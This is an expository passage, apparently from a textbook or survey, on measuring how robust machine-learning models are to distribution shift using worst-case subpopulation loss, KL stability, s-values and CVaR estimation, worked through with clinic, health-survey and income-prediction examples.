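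Duchi and Namkoong, who work with divergence balls, call the right choice of divergence and radius an important open question. They propose two heuristics for training. The first is to split the data into deliberately different validation sets, for example by sorting the records by label or loss, and compare candidate settings on them. They reason that differences within the available data give some idea of how far a future population might depart from it. The second uses an auxiliary sample from a subpopulation on which models do worse than average.

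Both need some adapting when the model is fixed. Sorting the records by the model's loss is circular, because CVaR with whole-record weights already averages over the group with the highest losses. Sorting by label avoids this but represents only changes in how common each label is.

An evaluator can use an auxiliary sample to calibrate the radius by measuring the model's error on the sample and finding the radius at which the worst-case error equals it. If another clinic supplies 60 records and the model is wrong on 5 of them, the error rate is 8.3 percent, which corresponds to a chi-square radius of 0.22 when only G's share may shift. But with so few records, the clinic's true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 18 percent, and the matching radius anywhere from zero to more than 3. Even a precise calibration describes only one clinic. Neither heuristic guarantees anything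 about a population that differs from the test data more than the calibration samples do.

### Fixing the acceptable loss instead

When nobody can commit to a size, the evaluator can fix the highest acceptable loss, $\bar\ell$, and look for the smallest shift that exceeds it. *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-Case Subpopulations* defines the robustness threshold as

$$\alpha^*=\inf\{\alpha : V_Z(\alpha)\le\bar\ell\},$$

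where $V_Z(\alpha)$ is the worst-case loss over subgroups of size at least $\alpha$, as before. Every subgroup with a share of at least $\alpha^*$ has an acceptable average loss, provided $\alpha^*$ is above zero, so a smaller threshold is better. A model with a threshold of 60 percent may be failing on a majority of the population. If even the average loss over the whole population is unacceptable, no size passes and the threshold does not exist. If the conditional risk is acceptable at every value of $Z$, the threshold is zero.

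The worst-case loss never rises as $\alpha$ increases, so bisection can find the threshold. Each step tests the value of $\alpha$ in the middle of the range and keeps the half that must contain the threshold.

In the running example a formula is enough. Let the acceptable error be 10 percent and let $Z$ be membership of G. For sizes between 10 and 100 percent, the worst reweighting raises G's share to $0.1/\alpha$, which gives an error rate of

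$$V_Z(\alpha)=0.033+(0.200-0.033)\,\frac{0.1}{\alpha}=0.033+\frac{0.0167}{\alpha}.$$

Setting this equal to 0.10 gives $\alpha^*=25$ percent, at which G makes up 40 percent of the population. If the weights may depend on the whole record, the worst-case error is $0.05/\alpha$. The threshold is then 50 percent, because half of the records can include all 50 errors, which gives that half an error rate of 10 percent.

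Under zero-one loss, the whole-record threshold is the average error divided by the acceptable error, so it ranks models exactly as accuracy does. It is also subject to the sampling error of the average. With 1,000 records, the true average error plausibly lies between 3.65 and 6.35 percent, so the whole-record threshold lies between about 37 and 64 percent.

### Kullback–Leibler stability

Namkoong, Ma and Glynn (2022), in *Minimax Optimal Estimation of Stability Under Distribution Shift*, measure the smallest damaging shift by its divergence. For a threshold $y$ on the average loss, the stability of a model is

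$$I_y=\min_{w\ge0}\;\{E[w\log w]\;:\;E[w\,\ell]\ge y,\;E[w]=1\}.$$

The minimized quantity is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the reweighted distribution from the original one, measured in nats when the logarithms are natural. Higher stability is better because the population has to change more before the loss reaches $y$.

The minimum over all reweightings has a dual with a single unknown:

$$I_y=\sup_{\lambda\ge0}\;\{\lambda y-\log E[e^{\lambda\ell}]\}.$$

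For any $\lambda\ge0$, let $P_\lambda$ be the distribution with weights proportional to $e^{\lambda\ell}$. The divergence of any reweighted distribution $Q$ from $P_\lambda$ equals its divergence from the original distribution, minus $\lambda$ times the average loss under $Q$, plus $\log E[e^{\lambda\ell}]$. Since a divergence cannot be negative, any $Q$ with an average loss of at least $y$ has a divergence from the original distribution of at least $\lambda y-\log E[e^{\lambda\ell}]$. The bound is exact when $\lambda$ is chosen so that $P_\lambda$ has an average loss of $y$.

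For the running example with $y$ at 10 percent, the closest whole-record reweighting doubles the weight on each error and lowers the weight on every correct record to 0.947. The stability is

$$0.10\log\frac{0.10}{0.05}+0.90\log\frac{0.90}{0.95}\approx0.021\text{ nats}.$$

The dual gives the same value at $\lambda=0.75$. If only group shares may change, G has to grow from 10 to 40 percent, and the stability is

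$$0.40\log\frac{0.40}{0.10}+0.60\log\frac{0.60}{0.90}\approx0.311\text{ nats},$$

about fifteen times as much. The table compares the three models from earlier, each with 50 errors in total.

| Errors in G | Share of G at which the error reaches 10% | $\alpha^*$ | Stability, group shares only | Stability, whole records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | none | 0% | infinite | 0.021 |
| 20 | 40% | 25% | 0.311 | 0.021 |
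| 50 | 20% | 50% | 0.044 | 0.021 |

The last column is constant because, under zero-one loss, whole-record stability depends on the model only through its average error, as does the whole-record worst case.

Large deviations theory, which studies the probabilities of rare averages, gives a way to interpret a stability measured in nats. If the population does *not* change, the probability that the average loss on $m$ new records reaches $y$ is at most $e^{-mI_y}$. For 100 new records in the running example, the bound on the probability of 10 or more errors is about 13 percent, and the exact probability is 2.8 percent. So if the stability is small, even a moderate sample from the same population could reach the threshold by chance.

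### Why stability can be hard to estimate

The dual contains the average of $e^{\lambda\ell}$, and a few very large losses can dominate it. Raising the threshold $y$ raises the best $\lambda$, so the estimate comes to depend on ever rarer records. Namkoong and colleagues work out how much this slows estimation for losses whose tails resemble a gamma distribution, meaning that the probability of a loss above $t$ falls roughly like $e^{-\sigma t}$. The distributions in their class have an average loss of at most $1/\sigma$, the threshold is above $1/\sigma$, and a shape parameter $\beta$ between ½ and 1 limits how large the best $\lambda$ can be. (Their symbol for it is $\alpha$, but it has nothing to do with group size.) With $n$ records, the best achievable worst-case error over this class is of order

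$$n^{-\min\left(\frac12,\;\frac{\beta}{\sigma y}\right)},$$

apart from logarithmic factors. Rates of this kind are called minimax because they describe the best estimator on the least favorable distribution. Putting the observed losses into the dual already achieves this rate, so a cleverer estimator could improve only the constants and logarithmic factors.

When $\sigma y$ is below $2\beta$, the error shrinks at the usual rate of $1/\sqrt n$, so halving it takes four times as many records. Above $2\beta$, $e^{\lambda\ell}$ can have infinite variance and the error shrinks more slowly. With $\beta=0.75$ and a threshold of $y=3/\sigma$, it shrinks like $n^{-1/4}$, so halving it takes sixteen times as many records. For a fixed threshold, lighter tails make the problem harder because the large losses that determine the answer appear less often in the sample. If $\sigma$ is even slightly uncertain,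 the error may shrink no faster than $1/\log n$.

These slow rates don't apply to zero-one loss or any other bounded loss, for which $e^{\lambda\ell}$ always has finite variance. The estimate can still be imprecise. In the running example, the plausible range for the average error corresponds to a whole-record stability between 0.010 and 0.039 nats.

### A test on health-survey data

Namkoong and colleagues tried the measure on the US National Health Interview Survey. Three models predicted from 396 inputs whether a low-income person had visited a doctor's office in the two weeks before the interview. The models used 2015 data, and the researchers checked them on later years up to 2018. The stability calculation allowed shifts only in the distribution of a few core variables, including education, working hours, health status and home visits by healthcare professionals. An auxiliary model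 predicted each model's error from those variables. The threshold was a 44 percent error rate.

| Model | Error on 2015 test data | Stability in nats |
|---|---|---|
| LightGBM (boosted decision trees) | 14.9% | 0.638 |
| Random forest | 15.3% | 0.709 |
| Logistic regression | 15.0% | 0.965 |

LightGBM had the lowest error in 2015 but also the lowest stability, and it remained the least stable for thresholds between 28 and 50 percent. Its accuracy fell substantially in the later years, while that of the other two models did not. The researchers traced the decline to the model's heavy reliance on the number of home visits, whose distribution changed greatly over time.

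The measure thus identified the model that failed, using only 2015 data. The size of the differences was less informative. LightGBM and the random forest were 0.07 nats apart and performed very differently in later years, whereas logistic regression was 0.26 nats above the random forest and performed about as well. Namkoong and colleagues conclude that the measure may be too conservative for such fine comparisons. In another of their experiments, two rules for scheduling jobs in a queue differed by only 0.011 nats, yet the more stable rule did clearly better under simulated changes in demand and service speed. Differences in stability are therefore hard to interpret without a reference point from the same application.

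### The s-value

Gupta and Rothenhäusler (2021), in *The s-value*, start from statistical findings, such as a positive effect of a treatment. They ask how little the population would have to change for the estimated quantity to become zero, and report

$$s=e^{-D},$$

where $D$ is the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence that achieves this. The s-value lies between 0 and 1, and a value near 1 means that a tiny shift could overturn the finding. If the quantity is a model's average loss minus the acceptable loss, then $D$ is the stability of Namkoong and colleagues and $s=e^{-I_y}$. The running example has an s-value of 0.98 for whole-record shifts and 0.73 for changes in G's share.

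An s-value contains information that a confidence interval or p-value lacks. Gupta and Rothenhäusler show this on Anscombe's quartet, four small data sets whose straight-line fits all have a slope of 0.5 and a p-value of 0.002. The s-values of the slopes are 0.465, 0.63, 0 and 0. In the data set with an s-value of 0.63, the points follow a curve, and putting more weight on the points around its peak flattens the fitted line. The data set with an s-value of 0.465 has an ordinary noisy trend. If only the distribution of the input may shift, its s-value drops to zero, which means the slope is no longer fragile.

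Based on experience, they recommend treating s-values above 0.6 as a sign of instability, but say the cutoff should depend on the expected shift. Keeping only a group with share $a$ of the population gives a divergence of $\log(1/a)$, which corresponds to an s-value of $a$. If a group's average loss reaches the acceptable limit, the s-value is at least that group's share. A value below 0.6 therefore rules out such failures in groups that make up 60 percent or more of the population, but the average loss could still reach the limit in a group that makes up half of it.

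The rule is too strict in another way for whole-record shifts under zero-one loss. A model with a 5 percent average error has an s-value above 0.6 for every acceptable error rate up to 38 percent, so it counts as unstable at any limit a hospital is likely to set. The three models in the health survey have s-values between 0.38 and 0.53, so all of them would count as stable, including the one whose accuracy fell. The results differ mostly because of the kind of shift allowed and the choice of 44 percent as the limit.

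Variable-specific s-values are more useful for diagnosis. Each allows the distribution of one variable, or one set of variables, to shift and keeps the conditional distribution of everything else given that variable fixed. In the hospital example with four groups of patients, the average error is 5 percent. Suppose the limit is 7 percent. If only age may shift, the share of older patients has to rise from 40 to 80 percent for the average error to reach the limit, and the s-value is 0.72. If only test ordering may shift, the share of patients with a test only has to rise from 18 to 38 percent, and the s-value is 0.90. The model is more sensitive to test ordering, so that is the variable to investigate first.

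### Reweighting and moving records together

None of these measures covers values that are absent from the test data. Blanchet, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Stability Evaluation via Distributional Perturbation Analysis*, therefore allow records to move as well as change weight. Changing a test record $\hat z$ with weight 1 into a record $z$ with weight $w$ has a cost of

$$\theta_1\,w\,d(z,\hat z)+\theta_2\,\phi(w).$$

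Here $d$ is the squared distance between the inputs, or infinite if the label changes. The convex function $\phi$ measures how far the weights are from equal, as an f-divergence does. The stability of the model is the lowest average cost at which its loss reaches a given limit while the weights average 1.

The parameters $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ set the penalties for moving records and for reweighting them. If $\theta_1$ is infinite, records cannot move, and with a Kullback–Leibler $\phi$ the criterion is $\theta_2$ times the stability of Namkoong and colleagues. If $\theta_2$ is infinite, records can move but each keeps a weight of 1. When both are finite, the change with the smallest total penalty usually combines moving and reweighting. Under zero-one loss, a correctly classified record either stays where it is or moves just far enough for the model to misclassify it, so the evaluator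 has to know how far each record is from the model's decision boundary.

Blanchet and colleagues examined models that predict whether a Californian earns more than $50,000 a year. Using 76 input features, they trained a logistic regression and a small neural network on 2,000 people and evaluated them on another 2,000. They set the error-rate limit at 40 percent and weighted the penalties 1 for moving records and 0.25 for reweighting them. To find which features mattered most, they repeated the calculation for each feature, allowing records to move only along that feature.

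The race indicator "American Indian" was among the five most sensitive features in both models, which prompted a check of accuracy by race. The neural network was right for 82 percent of people overall but only 72 percent in the worst-performing racial group. Retraining it to withstand changes in the "American Indian" indicator improved accuracy in the worst group more than training it against changes in all the race indicators.

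The search led to a real disparity, but the sensitivity score reflects only how easily the model's predictions change when the indicator changes and everything else about a person stays the same. A model that ignores race would get a reassuring score on this feature but could still be inaccurate for American Indians if its other inputs predicted their incomes poorly.

The ranking of models also depends on the cost weights, which set the penalties for moving records and for reweighting them. In the same study, a network trained to resist small changes in its inputs was the most stable when the penalty for moving records was low, and a network trained with extra emphasis on high-loss records was the most stable when the penalty for reweighting was low. The evaluator therefore has to choose the relative size of the two penalties and a scale for measuring distances between inputs.

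### Somebody still has to judge the shift

Namkoong and colleagues argue that people can state an acceptable loss more easily than a plausible amount of shift, and that fixing the loss avoids the difficulty of choosing a radius. This makes the calculation possible without a radius, but a pass or fail decision still requires both an acceptable loss and an amount of shift. The worst-case loss at size $\alpha$ is acceptable exactly when the robustness threshold is no larger than $\alpha$, apart from boundary cases where the threshold is zero. An evaluator who fixes a subpopulation size of 25 percent and compares the worst-case loss with 10 percent will therefore reach the same verdict as one who fixes an acceptable loss of 10 percent and compares the threshold with 25 percent. The same holds for a divergence radius and Kullback–Leibler stability.

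Choosing the acceptable loss first helps most when comparing models. If one model is more stable at every acceptable loss, as logistic regression was in the health survey when compared with LightGBM, nobody has to decide how large a shift is plausible. But the ranking can change with the loss limit. At a limit of 5.5 percent, the running example's model has a robustness threshold of 77 percent, while the model with 6 percent error in both groups exceeds the limit even without a shift. At 7 percent, the first model's threshold is 45 percent and the second's is zero, so the second is more stable.

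The acceptable loss may also be hard to state. In the health survey, the limit of 44 percent was about three times LightGBM's test error. The queueing experiment used twice the average cost of one scheduling rule, and Blanchet and colleagues used a 40 percent error rate for models whose own error rates were less than half that. None of these limits came from a user saying how much error would be tolerable.

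Namkoong and colleagues compare their approach to the debate about smoking and lung cancer. Critics suggested that some unrecorded factor, such as a hormone, might explain the association. Researchers calculated that the factor would have to be unrealistically strong, which made a causal link credible. That argument depended on people being able to recognize an unrealistic strength, and it is harder to recognize an unrealistic divergence in nats. If G's share rises from 10 to 40 percent, the divergence is 0.31. It is nearly the same if fifteen independent yes-or-no attributes each move from 50 to 60 percent, though a clinician might find one of these changes far more plausible than the other.

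The worst reweighting itself is easier to judge. Somebody who knows the clinics can assess the statement "The error reaches 10 percent if G makes up 40 percent of the patients" without knowing anything about divergences. Gupta and Rothenhäusler suggest using variable-specific s-values to decide what to find out about a new place. In their example, a job program has run in New York and officials want to know how well it would work in Boston. If the result is sensitive to age, the officials can look up the average age of Boston's job seekers, reweight the New York data as little as possible to match it, and recompute the effect.

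The same approach works for the hospital model, whose error reaches 7 percent when 38 percent of patients have the blood test. The predicted error is 5.2 percent at a new hospital that tests 20 percent of its patients and 6.7 percent at one that tests 35 percent. These predictions assume that the patients differ in no other relevant way, but they use a figure the hospital can supply instead of a guess about the size of the shift.

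## How sample size limits worst-case estimates

Most of the worst-case figures so far were calculated as if the test set were the whole population. A test set is only a sample, and a worst-case loss often has much larger sampling error than the average loss on the same records. The calculations below use whole-record reweighting, where the evaluator observes every loss directly. If the weights may depend only on core attributes, the evaluator must also estimate the conditional risk, which adds more error.

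The target is the worst-case loss $V$ over the population. The plug-in estimator replaces every population average in its definition with a sample average:

$$\hat V=\max_{w\ge0}\left\{\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n w_i\ell_i\;:\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n f(w_i)\le\rho,\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n w_i=1\right\}.$$

CVaR caps each weight at $1/\alpha$ instead of limiting the divergence. Every worst case computed from the 1,000 records of the running example is a plug-in estimate.

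Under zero-one loss, the whole-record worst case depends only on the average error, so the evaluator can put both ends of the average error's plausible range into the formulas to get a range for the worst case.

| Quantity | Estimate | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| Average error | 5.0% | 3.7–6.4% |
| CVaR at $\alpha=10\%$ | 50% | 36–64% |
| Worst case, chi-square ball of radius 4.5 | 70% | 60–80% |
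| Worst case, Cressie–Read ball with $k=1.5$, radius 2.88 | 78% | 69–85% |

For the chi-square ball, an error of one percentage point in the estimated average error rate becomes an error of about seven points in the worst-case estimate. In *The Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust PAC Learning under Cressie–Read Divergences*, Aigner-Horev, Rosenberg and Weiss (2026) show that this magnification is strongest for models that rarely err. At an average error rate of 0.5 percent, the factor is about 22.

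The plug-in estimate is also too low on average. The dual formula for CVaR takes the minimum over all cutoffs $\eta$. The sample version of the formula is correct on average at the cutoff that minimizes the population version, but the plug-in estimate uses the cutoff that gives the lowest value in the sample. Suppose the true error rate and $\alpha$ are both 5 percent, so that the true CVaR is 100 percent. A sample of 1,000 records gives a lower estimate if it has fewer than 50 errors, and no sample can give a higher one, so the estimates average about 94.5 percent. The highest error rate found among many named groups is instead too high on average.

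### The bound for one fixed model

The dual formula for a Cressie–Read ball raises each loss's excess over the cutoff to the power $k_*=k/(k-1)$ before averaging. If one loss exceeds the cutoff by twice as much as another, it adds 4 times as much to this average when $k=2$, 8 times as much when $k=1.5$ and 32 times as much when $k=1.25$. A few very high losses can therefore determine the result, and the estimate can be far too low if the sample contains none of them.

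Duchi and Namkoong bound the resulting error for a single model chosen before anyone looks at the test data. With probability at least $1-2e^{-t}$,

$$|\hat V-V|\le 10\,M\,c^2\max\left(\frac{c}{c-1},\,2\right)\left(\frac1k+\sqrt{t+2\log n}\right)n^{-1/\max(k_*,2)} .$$

The losses must lie between 0 and $M$, where $M$ is at least 1. The number of independent test records, $n$, must be at least 3 and at least $k$. The exponent $k$ must be above 1, and the radius $\rho$ enters through the constant from the dual formula, $c=(1+k(k-1)\rho)^{1/k}$. The number $t$ sets the confidence level, and $t=3.7$ gives 95 percent.

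The last factor gives the rate at which the error falls, apart from the logarithm of $n$ under the square root.

| $k$ | $k_*$ | Error falls like | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | $n^{-1/2}$ | 4 times |
| 1.5 | 3 | $n^{-1/3}$ | 8 times |
| 1.25 | 5 | $n^{-1/5}$ | 32 times |

For $k$ above 2, the rate stays at $n^{-1/2}$, the same as for an ordinary average.

The bound shows how fast the error shrinks as records are added, but it is too loose to use as a margin of error. For the chi-square ball of radius 4.5 and 1,000 records, it allows an error of about 30 in a quantity that cannot exceed 1, and it falls below 1 only at about 1.5 million records. It also grows without limit as the radius shrinks to zero, because $c$ approaches 1, even though the problem then reduces to estimating an ordinary average. Aigner-Horev and colleagues remove this defect for zero-one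 loss by working directly with the error rate instead of the dual formula. When they learn a classifier with a chi-square ball, the number of records needed for a given precision grows like $1+\rho$, again ignoring logarithmic factors. Raising the radius from 0.22 to 4.5 therefore takes roughly 4.5 times as much data for the same precision.

### Two populations that produce the same sample

No other estimator can improve on these rates by more than logarithmic factors. Duchi and Namkoong prove this with losses that are either 0 or $M$, where $M$ is rare but has a large effect on the worst case. Li (2026) gives a shorter version of the argument in *Sample Average Approximation for Distributionally Robust Optimization with φ-divergences*.

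Suppose a model never errs in one population and errs on one record in 2,000 in another. A sample of 1,000 records from the second population has a 61 percent chance of containing no errors, in which case the evaluator cannot tell which population it came from. Yet the worst-case error is zero for every ambiguity set in the first population and can be large in the second, as the table shows for ambiguity sets that cover every group of at least 10 percent. The last two columns give the number of test records that, if the model makes no errors on them, would establish with 95 percent confidence that the worst-case error is below a given limit.

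| Ambiguity set | Worst-case error in the second population | Error-free records for a 5% limit | Error-free records for a 2.5% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights capped at 10 (CVaR) | 0.5% | 600 | 1,200 |
| Chi-square ball | 6.8% | 10,900 | 43,400 |
| Cressie–Read ball, $k=1.5$ | 14.1% | 120,000 | 930,000 |
| Cressie–Read ball, $k=1.25$ | 22.8% | 4.8 million | 130 million |
| Kullback–Leibler ball | 39.1% | about $10^{22}$ | about $10^{42}$ |

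For the ball with $k=1.5$, if the evaluator reports a figure below 7 percent after an error-free sample, it is at least 7 points too low for the second population, and if the figure is above 7 percent, it is at least 7 points too high for the first. A better formula can't prevent this, because the data are the same in both cases. Halving the limit from 5 to 2.5 percent multiplies the required number of records by about 4, 8 and 28 for the three Cressie–Read balls (the chi-square ball has $k=2$), close to the factors of 4, 8 and 32 expected from the rates.

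The rows differ so much because a divergence ball allows heavier weights on rarer errors. In the second population, the chi-square ball allows a weight of about 135 on each error, and the Kullback–Leibler ball allows about 780. CVaR never allows a weight above 10.

Li uses this to derive the number of records needed for any f-divergence. Capping the weights in the ball at a level $L$ lowers the worst-case loss by at most an amount proportional to $L/f(L)$ and makes it easier to estimate. For the chi-square divergence, $f(L)/L$ grows in proportion to $L$, so a moderate cap is enough. For the Kullback–Leibler divergence, it grows only like $\log L$, so the cap and the number of records must grow exponentially as the required error shrinks.

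For some divergences, such as total variation with $f(t)=|t-1|$, $f(L)/L$ never exceeds a fixed limit, and no sample size is enough for every population. At a radius of 0.2, total variation allows 10 percent of the total probability to move onto the errors, however rare they are. A model that errs once in a billion records then has a worst-case error of 10 percent, while one that never errs has a worst-case error of zero. Li points out that this difficulty disappears under a broader definition that also lets probability move to records that never occur in the population, because the worst case then no longer jumps when errors become possible.

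### What the slow rates mean for a particular test set

The lower bound is a minimax result, so it describes the best estimator on its least favorable population. It limits what any estimator can guarantee for all populations, but it does not predict an estimator's error on a typical data set. The hardest population also changes with the sample size. For a sample of 1,000 records, it might have one error per 2,000 records, and for a sample of 100,000, one per 200,000.

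Duchi and Namkoong call such results "sometimes pessimistic" and add an asymptotic theory, which keeps the population fixed while the sample grows. They prove that the parameters of a robustly trained model approach their ideal values at the usual rate of $1/\sqrt n$ if the losses have enough finite moments and the worst-case problem is smooth near its solution. For a fixed model under zero-one loss, the same rate holds because the worst case is a smooth function of the error rate, except at an error rate of zero and at the point where the worst case reaches 100 percent.

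The two results are consistent. If the model errs on one record in 2,000, a sample of 1,000 will probably contain no errors, and the estimate may be far off. A sample of 100,000 will contain about 50 errors, and from then on quadrupling the data roughly halves the estimation error, even for $k=1.25$. The slow rate appears only if the model's error rate is allowed to fall as the sample grows, so that its errors always remain too rare to appear reliably in the sample.

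Aigner-Horev and colleagues show where the transition comes from. Let $p$ be the model's true error rate. When errors are rare, sampling error in $p$ is about $\sqrt{p/n}$, and the ball magnifies it by a factor of order $(\rho/p)^{1/k}$. The product is proportional to

$$\frac{\rho^{1/k}}{\sqrt n}\;p^{\,1/2-1/k}.$$

For the chi-square ball, the exponent of $p$ is zero, so this part of the estimation error is about the same whether the model's mistakes are rare or common. For $k$ below 2, the exponent is negative, so the estimation error grows as $p$ falls. It is largest when $p$ is about $1/n$, where a sample may contain no mistakes. Substituting $p=1/n$ gives the slow rate, $n^{-1/k_*}$.

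The running example is far from that situation, since its test set contains 50 errors. The plausible range is 16 points wide for the ball with $k=1.5$ and 20 points wide for the chi-square ball, even though the chi-square ball has the better minimax rate. With 100,000 records and the same error rate, both ranges would be about a tenth as wide. An evaluator can therefore learn more about the precision of a worst-case estimate by counting the errors in the test set, or the records with very high losses, than from the minimax rate alone.

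### CVaR rests on a small part of the sample

For bounded losses, CVaR keeps the $1/\sqrt n$ rate at every $\alpha$, because no record can have a weight above $1/\alpha$. The price is a factor that grows as $\alpha$ shrinks. Li proves that estimating CVaR to within $\epsilon$, for losses between $-B$ and $B$, takes a number of records of order

$$\frac{B^2}{\alpha\,\epsilon^2},$$

apart from logarithms, and that no estimator needs fewer for every population. Going from an $\alpha$ of 5 percent to 1 percent thus takes about five times as much data for the same precision.

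Zero-one loss shows why the factor is $1/\alpha$ and not $1/\alpha^2$. The CVaR is the error rate $e$ divided by $\alpha$, capped at 100 percent, so below the cap its standard error is $\sqrt{e(1-e)/n}$ divided by $\alpha$. If $e$ is well above $\alpha$, the CVaR is at the cap and sampling error hardly matters. Estimation is hardest when $e$ is comparable to $\alpha$, where the standard error is of order $1/\sqrt{\alpha n}$. An ordinary average over $\alpha n$ records has the same precision, so $\alpha n$ is an effective sample size.

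Consider a better model than the one in the running example, with only 5 errors on the 1,000 records.

| $\alpha$ | Records in the worst group | Estimated CVaR | Effect of one more error | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,000 | 0.5% | 0.1 points | 0.2–1.2% |
| 10% | 100 | 5% | 1 point | 1.6–12% |
| 5% | 50 | 10% | 2 points | 3–23% |
| 1% | 10 | 50% | 10 points | 16–100% |

At $\alpha=1$ percent, ten records determine the estimate, and one more error would raise it from 50 to 60 percent. The evaluator could not tell whether the true figure was 20 percent or 90 percent. All the rows depend on the same five errors, so their relative uncertainty is the same until the CVaR reaches 100 percent. With a graded loss, such as squared error, records outside the worst group affect the estimate only by having lower losses than the records inside it.

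*PAC-Bayesian Bound for the Conditional Value at Risk* (2020) gives a finite-sample bound for losses between 0 and 1 in which $\alpha n$ replaces $n$. The bound is smaller when the CVaR is small. If the true CVaR is 50 percent at $\alpha=10$ percent, the bound allows the estimate from 1,000 records to be up to 28 percentage points too low at 95 percent confidence. For zero-one loss, an exact calculation gives 11 points. For unbounded losses with light tails, the paper's bound has a factor of $1/\alpha$ instead of $1/\sqrt\alpha$, but its authors conjecture that the larger factor is unnecessary.

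Heavy-tailed losses can slow the rate itself. For a fixed model, *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2026) limits how far the estimate falls below the true CVaR by an amount proportional to

$$\frac1\alpha\,n^{-\lambda/(1+\lambda)},$$

where a smaller $\lambda$ corresponds to a heavier tail. At $\lambda=1$, which corresponds to a finite variance, this is the square-root rate. At $\lambda=0.5$ it is $n^{-1/3}$, so halving the bound takes eight times as much data, as it does for the Cressie–Read ball with $k=1.5$. The cap on the weights limits how much a record counts, but not how large its loss can be.

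### Choosing a model on the same data

Duchi and Namkoong's bound is for one fixed model, so it applies when a reviewer tests a finished model on new records, but not when a developer computes the worst-case loss of many candidates on one test set and reports the lowest.

Suppose 100 models each have a true error rate of 5 percent and make their errors independently. On 1,000 records, the one with the fewest errors will make about 34. Its estimated CVaR at $\alpha=10$ percent is then 34 percent, although the true value is 50 percent. Over the chi-square ball of radius 4.5, its estimated worst-case error is 58 percent, although the true value is 70 percent. In practice, candidate models often make many of the same errors, which makes the underestimate smaller.

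A valid statement about the chosen model needs a uniform bound, which limits the estimation error of all the candidates at once. For a list of $N$ candidates, the probabilities that the individual bounds fail add up to at most $2Ne^{-t}$. Going from one model to 100 at 95 percent confidence means raising $t$ from 3.7 to 8.3, which makes little difference to the bound.

Because training searches an infinite family of models, Duchi and Namkoong count how many models are needed to approximate every loss function in the family to within a small distance on every possible record. If the loss changes smoothly with $d$ parameters, the expression under the square root in their bound grows from $t+2\log n$ to $t+2d\log(2n)$. With 1,000 records and 10 parameters, the square root rises from about 4.2 to 12.5. The worst-case loss of the selected model exceeds that of the best model in the family by at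 most twice the uniform error, because the estimate may be too low for the selected model and too high for the best one.

This way of counting fails for some families of classifiers. A slight change in a decision boundary can turn a correct prediction into an error, so two nearly identical classifiers may still differ by a full unit of zero-one loss on some record. Aigner-Horev and colleagues use the VC dimension instead, and find that the required number of records grows in proportion to

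$$d+\log(1/\delta),$$

where $d$ is now the VC dimension and $\delta$ is the permitted probability of failure. At $\delta=5$ percent the logarithm is 3, so a family with a VC dimension of 100 needs roughly thirty times as many records as a single model. For the chi-square ball, their analysis also reduces the cost of greater precision. The earlier upper bound for such families implied that halving the error could take 16 times the data, and they show that about 4 times is enough.

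The evaluator can avoid a uniform bound by splitting the test data, as in the search for the worst group. They choose the model on one part and evaluate it on the other, where the bound for one fixed model applies. But if each part has 500 records, the estimate at $\alpha=1$ percent depends on only five records.

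## Estimation when each group's loss must be predicted

When the weights may depend only on the core attributes $Z$, the worst case is the CVaR of the conditional risk $\mu(Z)$, which must be estimated because each test record gives only one loss. For example, a record shows whether the model was wrong about one 71-year-old patient, but not how often it is wrong about similar patients. If $Z$ has only a few categories, the evaluator can average the observed losses in each. With a continuous attribute such as age, or with dozens of attributes, most combinations of values occur only once, so the evaluator has to predict each record's risk from the losses of similar records.

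Using the observed losses would give the whole-record worst case, so the evaluator instead uses predictions from a regression of the loss on $Z$, the second model from the search for the worst subgroup. Errors in this regression carry over into the worst-case estimate.

These errors can make the estimate too high or too low. Suppose a model is wrong 5 percent of the time whatever the value of $Z$, and the predicted risks scatter around 5 percent with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. The highest tenth of the predictions then average 8.5 percent, so the model seems to have a weak subgroup when it has none. A regression that smooths too heavily makes the estimate too low, because it predicts risks close to the average for everyone, including the groups on which the model fails.

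The same problem arises in studies of treatments, where statisticians must estimate the effect on each kind of person before they can find the people who benefit least. Jeong and Namkoong (2020), in *Assessing External Validity Over Worst-case Subpopulations*, developed an estimator for the average treatment effect in the worst subpopulation of a given size, and the methods below build on it. The problem is harder for treatments in that nobody observes the effect on any individual, because each person either gets the treatment or doesn't, as Kallus (2022) points out in *Treatment Effect Risk*. By contrast, an evaluator of a prediction model observes every record's loss.

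### The two-stage estimator

The 2021 conference version of *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-Case Subpopulations* used a plug-in estimator, which puts the predicted risks directly into the CVaR formula. The expanded version adds a correction for errors in the predictions.

1. Divide the $n$ test records into $K$ equal parts, called folds, and set one fold aside.
2. On the other folds, regress the loss on $Z$ by least squares to get a predicted risk $\hat\mu(Z)$. Any machine-learning method can do this.
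3. On the same folds, find the cutoff $\hat q$ that a share $\alpha$ of the predicted risks reach. This step needs no labels, so the evaluator can add unlabeled records, which are usually cheap.
4. On the fold set aside, compute the CVaR of the predicted risks.
5. For each record in that fold whose predicted risk reaches the cutoff, subtract the predicted risk from the observed loss. Add up these residuals, divide by $\alpha$ times the number of records in the fold, and add the result to the CVaR.
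6. Repeat with each fold set aside in turn and average the $K$ results.

With $E_k$ for the average over fold $k$, and $\hat\tau(Z)=\frac1\alpha\mathbf 1\{\hat\mu(Z)\ge\hat q\}$ for the estimated worst weights, the result for one fold is

$$\hat V_k=\min_\eta\left\{\eta+\frac1\alpha E_k(\hat\mu(Z)-\eta)_+\right\}+E_k\bigl[\hat\tau(Z)\,(\ell-\hat\mu(Z))\bigr].$$

The first term is the plug-in estimate and the second is the correction.

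To see what the correction does in the hospital example, suppose the regression pulls its predictions towards the average and the held-out fold has the same makeup as the full test set.

| Patients | Share | Actual error rate | Predicted risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older, test ordered | 12% | 15% | 11% |
| Younger, test ordered | 6% | 10% | 8% |
| Older, no test | 28% | 5% | 5% |
| Younger, no test | 54% | 2.2% | 3% |

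At $\alpha=18$ percent, the regression correctly selects the patients with a test. Their predicted risks average 10 percent, so the plug-in estimate is 10 percent. Their actual error rate is 13.3 percent, so the residuals average 3.3 points. Adding this average to the plug-in estimate gives 13.3 percent, the correct worst case.

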